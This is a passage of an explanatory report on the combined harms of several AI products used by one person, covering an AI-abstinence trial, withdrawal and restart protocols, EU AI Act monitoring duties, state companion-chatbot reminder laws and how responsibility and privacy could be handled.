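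Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent working, emotional state or general well-being. Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

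Some participants said they asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. In written answers, about 42% of the fourteen-day group described better social interactions, another 42% reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. Some people can therefore do badly even when the average effect is small.

These results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed, though the researchers got similar results after adjusting for this. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but the researchers relied on participants to report using other assistants on their phones.

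The trial also provides little evidence about companion chatbots. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would miss AI most. The lack of a significant effect on emotional state is reassuring for someone who drafts emails with an assistant, but it doesn't show that a person can safely lose a chatbot they regard as a partner.

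Social media experiments are larger and often longer, but they concern a different technology. Zhao and colleagues cite work by the economist Hunt Allcott and others. In one experiment, people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day and improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. They spent more time with family and friends, more time watching television alone, and less time on other social media. Before the 2020 election, deactivating for six weeks instead of one improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

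Judging by these averages, an ordinary user should expect a small benefit from a break, and an evaluator should record what fills the time, because an hour with friends and an hour of television would leave the same gap in an app's usage log.

### A withdrawal protocol for AI

The table adapts the medical protocol to AI systems and applies it to companion B, the example user's second companion app. The protocol is an untested proposal.

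| Decision | General rule | Companion B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for use | Ask what the person would miss and whether something else provides it | Company on the way to work; companion A does much the same job |
| Candidate | Start with high harm and low benefit, then consider ease of stopping and willingness | Yes: 20 minutes a day, possible night notifications, user willing to try |
| Taper or stop | Stop at once if the system is dangerous or little used; consider a taper if the person relies on it for comfort | Stop on 18 January 2027 |
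| Export of data | Save what the person wants and check that the files open | Save conversations and mood ratings; keep the account until the review |
| Human support | Choose someone who knows the date and will get in touch | A friend phones twice a week |
| Outcome | Choose one main measure before stopping | Weekly loneliness, rated from 0 to 10 |
| Date of review | Allow time for early distress to fade | 15 February, compared with 4–17 January |
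| Restart rule | Define "worse" in advance and limit the use that resumes | If loneliness is two points above its starting level for two weeks, resume at ten minutes a day without notifications |

The sleep coach and companion A are more dangerous to the user than companion B, so they come first. After the accident, the user should already have paused the coach's cuts and put the phone out of reach at night. Making both changes at once makes it harder to tell which one helped, but safety matters more here. Companion B can wait until the user's sleep has recovered and the December holidays are over, since the holidays change how much time people spend with others.

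The friend's calls also complicate the test, since any improvement could come from them. That is acceptable because the user mainly needs to know whether life is better under the whole plan. The user should also check companion A's log. If use of companion A rises by 20 minutes a day, the user has only moved the same conversations to another app.

Someone who has thoughts of suicide after losing an AI companion needs to contact a crisis service or a doctor the same day, regardless of when the next review is planned. Restarting the system is not a substitute for that help.

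Companion A needs a different plan, because the user has two years of history with it and now talks to it for two hours a day. Cutting back to the old half hour after dinner may be enough, and the user could do this in steps, for example by ending the chats fifteen minutes earlier every few days. No trial appears to have compared tapering off a companion app with stopping suddenly, so the pace should depend on how the user reacts.

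The withdrawal effect of giving up an agent is more practical, because the agent's work stops. Before removing the finance agent, the user should list every payment it makes, take over those payments for a month, and only then revoke its access to the account. When companion B's subscription ends, the user should check that the finance agent isn't still paying for it.

### What an improvement after stopping proves

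Stopping a system also tests whether it was causing harm. In medicine, stopping a suspected drug to see whether a reaction fades is called a dechallenge, and giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns is called a rechallenge.

The effect of withdrawing a system depends on what else the person uses. The example user lost 95 minutes of sleep a night when using both the coach and companion A, but would have lost only 20 with the coach alone and 15 with the companion alone. Dropping the companion would recover 75 minutes, and dropping the coach would recover 80. These gains add up to 155 minutes, more than the user lost, because each includes the same 60 minutes due to the interaction. If the user dropped the coach and slept 80 minutes longer, they might conclude that the companion was almost harmless. They could then install another app that gets them up at night, and the problem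 would return.

A single improvement is weak evidence even when only one system changes, because people tend to quit when things are at their worst, and bad periods often pass on their own. In the trial by Humphreys and colleagues, median anxiety fell by 2.5 points both among people offered the website and among the controls, although only 12 of the 161 participants stopped their benzodiazepine. A person who stopped and improved by that much would probably have credited the improvement to stopping.

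The same thing could happen with companion B. Suppose the user's loneliness averages 5 out of 10, and they stop using the app in a week when it reaches 8. If half of any departure from the average usually carries over to the next week, the expected score for that week is 6.5. The user would feel 1.5 points better even if the app had no effect. This is why the plan starts with two ordinary weeks of ratings.

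Repeating the change makes the evidence stronger. Suppose that companion B has no effect and that loneliness varies at random between periods of equal length:

- After one stop, the chance that the period without the app is better than the one before is 1/2.
- If the user then restarts, the chance that the period without it is better than both periods with it is 1/3.
- After a second stop and restart, the chance that both periods without it are better than the periods on either side is 2/15, or about 13%.

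A single-person crossover trial improves on this by choosing the order at random. Either way, each period has to be long enough for withdrawal effects to pass, because they may make a useful change look harmful in the first days without a companion. Benefits may also take time to build up, since Zhao and colleagues found that the difference in daily social contact widened during the fortnight.

A rechallenge is reasonable for mild loneliness but not for a serious harm. The example user should never resume the late chats and the coach's cuts together just to see whether they fall asleep at the wheel again.

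### When the supplier ends the service

A supplier may close an app, replace its model or suspend an account without notice, so the user can't reduce their use gradually and often can't resume it. Someone who relied on the system for comfort should first tell a friend or relative what has happened, even if it feels embarrassing. If the system was an agent, the urgent task is to find out which payments, bookings or reminders have stopped.

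Next, the person should save whatever data they can still access and cancel any subscription. In Europe, people can ask the company for a copy of their personal data as long as the company still has it. Exporting anything important every few months is a better precaution, because the export button may disappear with the app.

Waiting a week or two before choosing a replacement is also worthwhile, unless the system did something essential. Many people will want to paste their old conversations into a new companion. This may ease the loss, but it can also carry an old problem into the new app, as happened with histories of delusional spirals in the *DelusionEval* tests.

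The person should write down the date of the closure and how they are sleeping and feeling, then repeat the notes for several weeks. If a problem fades, the closed system may have contributed to it, but this inference needs the same caution as one drawn from any single improvement.

An app's closure gives researchers evidence they can't get from voluntary quitting. All users lose the app on the same day, including those who were doing well, so the comparison doesn't depend on people who quit at their worst moment. Researchers could compare these users with users of a similar app that stayed open. The result would include the shock of sudden loss, so a planned withdrawal might go better. Researchers would also need ratings from before the announcement, which only a survey already under way could provide.

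## Who is responsible for the combination

Before the example user fell asleep while driving, the sleep coach's supplier had data on the user's short nights, companion A's supplier had data on the late chats, and the phone had a log of both apps. Nobody had the job of putting these facts together. In medicine, drug makers, pharmacists, doctors and regulators share the equivalent job. Their system has gaps, but it is a useful standard for judging AI rules.

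### How medicine divides the work

Testing for drug interactions starts with the drug's maker. *Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), a guideline from ICH, an international council of drug regulators and industry, covers the tests a maker should run during development. The maker has to find out whether other drugs change the new drug's level in the body, and whether the new drug changes theirs.

Many of these interactions involve enzymes, the proteins that break drugs down. If one enzyme accounts for at least 25% of a drug's elimination, the maker generally has to study what happens when people take the drug with a strong blocker of that enzyme. The enzyme's share limits how much blocking it can raise exposure to the drug. If an enzyme that accounts for 25% of elimination is completely blocked, the body clears the drug at 75% of the normal rate, so exposure rises by a third (1 ÷ 0.75). If the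 enzyme accounts for 90%, exposure rises tenfold.

To find out whether the new drug itself blocks an enzyme, the maker compares the drug's highest free concentration in the blood with the concentration that would block roughly half of the enzyme. If the blood concentration is less than 2% of that half-blocking concentration, the drug blocks at most about 2% of the enzyme, and the maker can usually rule out this kind of interaction without a study in people.

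Drug makers cannot test a new drug with every other drug, so they use a few well-understood ones as stand-ins. Cyclosporine, for example, blocks several of the proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells. If cyclosporine does not change the new drug's level in the blood, the maker may not need to test blockers of each protein separately. The developer of a sleep coach could similarly test it with one very engaging late-night app. But it is harder to identify which AI system would interact most strongly with the one being tested. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a moderately warm chatbot produced more attachment than the warmest one.

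The ICH guideline leaves out pairs of drugs that act on the same bodily function, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere. It would only partly cover the sleep coach and companion A, because part of the harm comes from each product reducing sleep directly.

Once a drug is approved, its label lists the known interactions. A pharmacist checks each new prescription against the patient's other medicines, a doctor reviews all of the patient's medicines from time to time, and the regulator monitors reports of side effects and can change the label.

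Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, the drugs behind the muscle damage reports described earlier, show why a label is not enough. In 1999, the US label included an instruction to doctors not to combine them, but some patients continued to receive both. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001. By then, the US regulator had reports of 31 deaths from the muscle damage, and 12 of those patients had also taken gemfibrozil.

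Someone has to apply the warning to each patient, which is difficult when a patient has several prescribers and no shared record. A specialist's software can check a new drug only against the medicines it has on file, and a pharmacist's check can miss an interaction for the same reason when a patient uses two pharmacies. Even a complete record does not solve the problem if the software warns so often that doctors stop reading the warnings.

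### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, gives providers part of this responsibility. *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. "Where relevant", this must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems".

Few of the example user's systems are likely to fall under this duty. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the high-risk areas, including employment, education, credit, insurance, biometrics, law enforcement and safety components in products such as medical devices. A bank's credit model would count, but a video feed or an ordinary companion app probably would not. Companion B might count if it infers the user's mood from their voice, because the Act treats emotion recognition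 as a high-risk use of biometrics.

Article 72 doesn't define "interaction". It could mean that two systems exchange data, or that their combined effect on a person differs from what their separate effects predict. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the analysis to "other devices and software" but doesn't specify which meaning applies. The provider also initially decides whether an analysis is relevant. Under a narrow reading, the provider could check that two programs work together technically and ignore what they do to the person.

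Even a willing provider would often lack the data. It can use information from the organisations that deploy its system and from other sources, but a bank does not know which companion app its customer uses. The duty is easier to carry out in a hospital, which has the results of all its models. The provider of a kidney model could work with the hospital to find out whether the kidney alerts were distorting the records used to train a mortality model.

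The European Commission's *Annex IV* contains a matching duty. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must explain, where applicable, how the system interacts or can interact with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. It must also include the monitoring plan. Providers prepare this documentation for regulators, so it doesn't serve the same purpose as a drug label, which doctors and patients can read.

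These duties will have little practical effect before December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the documentation duty. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify these systems and set their requirements start later.

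Many systems already in use will be exempt for longer. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. If it did not, a supplier could change how its product affects people without having to study the result.

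Guidance is also late. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, which leaves providers three months before the first deadline.

The *Post market monitoring guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, reproduces the sentence about interaction but gives no steps for carrying out the analysis. Its suggested indicators include predictions per minute, processor use and failed logins. In one example, a smart insulin pump triggers an alarm when it jumps from about 45 predictions a minute to 3,640. This alarm would not detect that a diet app had told the same patient to skip lunch.

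However, the Spanish agency recommends watching for unusual changes in a system's inputs. This indicator could help, because such a change may be the first sign that another system has started to alter those inputs. The Commission's template could ask providers to list the systems that commonly supply their own system's inputs or act on the same person, and to check whether results change when one of these is added or updated.

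### Devices intended for use together

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a stronger rule for devices that manufacturers intend to be used with other devices or equipment. The whole combination must be safe and must not impair the performance of any part. The label or instructions must state any restrictions on using the combination. A company that packages several devices and sells them as a set must also verify that they are compatible.

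The two blood pressure controllers in the earlier example could each work well alone but make the pressure swing when used together. Under this rule, a manufacturer that intended them for joint use would have to test them together and prevent the swings. But if a hospital bought them from two companies and neither intended its controller for use with the other, the rule would not clearly require either company to test the pair.

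The rule is less likely to apply to the sleep coach. The coach is a medical device only if its supplier intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating insomnia. The supplier also doesn't intend anyone to use it with a companion app. A supplier can therefore limit its responsibility by what it writes in the instructions.

A better test would be whether a supplier can reasonably foresee the combination. The European Union already uses a similar test in its ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, and systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". If a survey showed that one in ten of the coach's customers used a companion app at night, the coach's supplier could hardly call the combination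 unforeseeable.

### The three-hour reminder

New York and California both have laws that make companion chatbots interrupt long conversations, and both set the timer separately for each operator.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) covers users of all ages. The operator must tell the user at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, but need not give this opening notice more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the state lawmaker Alex Bores says the interruption is meant to stop people from developing feelings for the chatbot.

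California's reminder also includes advice to take a break, but *CA SB243* (LegiScan) requires it only for users the operator knows are minors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must tell other users that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. A July 2025 draft, summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours.

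The table shows how many notices each state requires when someone spends eight and a half hours in one day talking to companion chatbots. The counts assume that leaving an app ends a "continuing" interaction, a term neither law appears to define.

| How the person spends 8.5 hours | New York: notices to any user | California: break reminders to a known minor |
|---|---|---|
| One app without a pause | 3 (at the start, 3 hours and 6 hours) | 2 (at 3 hours and 6 hours) |
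| Three apps in turn, 2 hours 50 minutes each | 3 (at the start of each app) | 0 |
| One app in three sittings of 2 hours 50 minutes | 1 (at the start of the first sitting) | 0 |
| Three apps, switching every half hour | 3 (all within the first hour) | 0 |

In New York, someone who uses three apps one after another sees as many notices as someone who stays on one, at nearly the same times. But someone who keeps switching among the three receives all three notices in the first hour and then none for seven and a half hours. In California, a minor who uses three apps one after another gets no break reminder.

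None of the three operators has broken the law in these examples. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but only for an operator that fails to give a required notice. New York's law may also not cover some chatbots. According to Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws*, it is likely to cover products built to form an ongoing emotional relationship. The Pew survey suggests that many people seek emotional support from general assistants instead.

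An operator could fix part of the problem alone by counting total minutes per day instead of minutes without a pause. That would help someone who uses one app in three sittings. The phone would have to add up the time for someone who uses three apps, which it can do without revealing the person's use of the other apps to any operator.

Neither change would produce a three-hour reminder for the example user, who spends 140 minutes a day on two companions. The harm comes from chatting at one in the morning, so a reminder linked to the user's planned bedtime would be more useful than one linked to total time.

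### Who could do the pharmacist's job

The table compares five candidates for a role like the pharmacist's. Whoever fills it would check a person's AI systems against known warnings before a dangerous pair does harm.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Privacy | Market power | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's operating system | Apps, times and notifications on that phone | Mixed: its maker earns money from apps | Good if the check stays on the phone | Very high | Unclear |
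| Assistant working for the user | Whatever the user connects or tells it | Good only if the user is the real customer | Poor: one system holds almost everything | High once it holds years of history | Unclear; suppliers usually disclaim it |
| Clinician | Health and symptoms, but seldom the list of AI systems | Good, but short of time | Good: duty of confidentiality | Low | Clear in principle, but no standard of care yet |
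| Public body | Reports from many people, but no view of daily use | Public safety, subject to budgets and politics | Good with reports, poor with individual logs | None commercially, but legal powers | Hard to sue |
| Companies jointly | Almost everything, if they link accounts | Poor: each profits from use and can blame the others | Very poor | High: they could shut out newcomers | Strong if the law makes them share it |

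The phone is the only candidate that already has a record of both apps at one in the morning, and it can also act by muting notifications or blocking an app. It does not cover the work laptop, the television or the bank's models. The main problem is that Apple and Google control the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, take a commission on many app subscriptions, and supply AI products of their own. If a phone warned about companion A but never about the phone maker's own assistant, users could not tell whether the warning was motivated by safety or competition. Someone else should therefore write the rules, and the phone should apply them to every app.

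An assistant could do more than a phone, such as asking how the user feels, keeping the inventory up to date, and recording job and loan applications. But it would be the example user's seventh system, which raises the number of pairs from 15 to 21, and it may share a model with one of the systems it checks. The example user's general assistant would be a poor choice because it comes from their employer, who should not have a list of the user's companion apps and late-night chats. A suitable assistant would be one the user pays for, from a company that sells none of the products it reviews.

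Clinicians are well placed to handle serious cases, because they can connect lost sleep to the user's health, medicines and driving. But they could not review everyone, since a half-hour review for each of a million people would take 500,000 hours, about a year's work for 300 full-time clinicians. They also have no equivalent of the BNF for AI systems. The most realistic step is for doctors to ask patients with new insomnia, debt or delusions which AI systems they use.

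A public body is better suited to the regulator's role than to the pharmacist's. It could collect reports, require suppliers to hand over version histories, and publish warnings without needing to know what any particular person does from day to day.

The companies together have the most information, but they also have bad reasons to pool it. Linking a person's accounts across a companion app, a video feed and a bank would create a detailed profile that all of them would like to use for other purposes. They could still share the cost of harm without sharing data about every customer if a court had a way to divide that cost.

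In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the gains from cooperation, which also works for losses. Each party's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. For the example user, the coach adds 20 minutes of lost sleep a night if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, so its share is 50. The companion adds 15 or 75, so its share is 45. The shares sum to the full 95 minutes, and each supplier is assigned half of the 60 minutes caused by the interaction.

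Splitting responsibility for the interaction equally is reasonable if both suppliers could have prevented it equally easily. Here, the coach's supplier could have had the coach suggest a book instead of "something quiet", so a court might reasonably assign that supplier a larger share. A supplier that expects to pay part of the cost also has a reason to look for such fixes before anyone is hurt.

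Responsibility is probably best divided, as in medicine. A public body would write the warnings and study reports, the phone would apply the warnings privately, and clinicians would see people already harmed. An independent assistant could offer more to anyone who wanted it.

### Surveillance and free choice

Privacy advocates could object that a shared record of someone's AI systems would be surveillance, even if its purpose were safety. The objection is strong because the example user's inventory reveals loneliness, poor sleep, debts and a dangerous incident while driving. Insurers, employers, the police and an abusive partner could have reasons to want that information.

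Removing the person's name would not make such a record safe, because the set of systems could still identify them. There are about 963 billion ways to choose six systems from 300 popular products, more than 100 for every person alive. Real choices cluster around a few products, so many people would share a set, but anyone with an unusual mix could be the only person who has it. Adding times of use would identify still more people.

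Checking for a known problem doesn't require a shared record. A phone can download the full list of warnings and compare it with its own apps, so the publisher of the warnings never learns which ones applied. Researchers who need data from many people can recruit volunteers. Some risk remains, because anyone who can unlock the phone can see its log. The phone should delete detailed entries after about three months, which is as far back as the proposed incident report goes, and let the owner delete them sooner.

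Another objection is that adults are free to combine legal products as they like. Someone may prefer to talk to an AI companion at one in the morning rather than sleep, and a stranger has no standing to call that a mistake. There is also no evidence of harm for most pairs of systems, so a general power to block combinations would interfere with many people for little benefit.

Warning people does not take away this freedom. Mrs Poly would still have been free to take aspirin and diclofenac after someone explained the risk, but she could not weigh a risk that nobody had mentioned. Likewise, a user cannot weigh the risk of chatting late if they do not know that the coach will respond by cutting their time in bed.

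The case for free choice is also weaker for children, who need more protection than adults, and for people screened by an employer's or lender's system, which they did not choose. It is also weaker when the combination endangers other people who did not agree to it, as when it makes a driver sleepy. Even in these cases, the least intrusive step should come first. For example, the coach can stop shortening its customer's time in bed without anyone banning the companion.

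### Duties that need no central record

Several duties would reduce the risk from combinations without anyone collecting a list of each person's AI systems. The first is to test each major product with standard partners, as drug makers do. If 300 products are in common use, they form 44,850 pairs, but testing each product with five standard partners takes 1,500 tests. That is still a lot of testing, because each test needs about 128 people to detect even a 60-minute interaction, so regulators should start with widely used products that have a specific route to serious harm. The supplier would publish the results with the versions tested, and repeat the tests after a major change to the model.

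Each supplier could also publish a short label listing what its product tends to increase or reduce, such as sleep, spending or time with other people. On the coach's label, the supplier would disclose that the coach reduces sleep in the early weeks of use and advise customers to keep their phone out of reach at night.

Asking the user directly takes even less work. Before each cut to the planned time in bed, the coach could ask what the user does after getting up at night. If the user talks to a chatbot or watches videos, the coach would suggest a specific alternative, such as a book, and postpone the cut. The answer could be kept on the user's phone.

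Phones could signal every app when the owner's chosen quiet hours begin. Companion apps would then hold their notifications and ask before starting a long conversation, and video feeds would stop playing the next item automatically. The signal would not reveal which other apps the person has, but it would reveal roughly when they sleep, so the law should forbid apps from storing it. Adults could turn the signal off.

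Suppliers should also announce changes to their models, include other systems in their incident forms, and give notice before ending a service. California's legislature dropped a similar duty from its law. The July 2025 draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, which each company could do without knowing anything about the others.

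Organisations that make decisions about people can reduce shared failures in a similar way. Suppose three employers use the same screening tool and it wrongly rejects a qualified applicant at all three. If each employer sends a random one in five of the tool's rejections to a human recruiter, the chance that at least one recruiter sees the application is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The employers don't need to exchange data or even know that they use the same tool.
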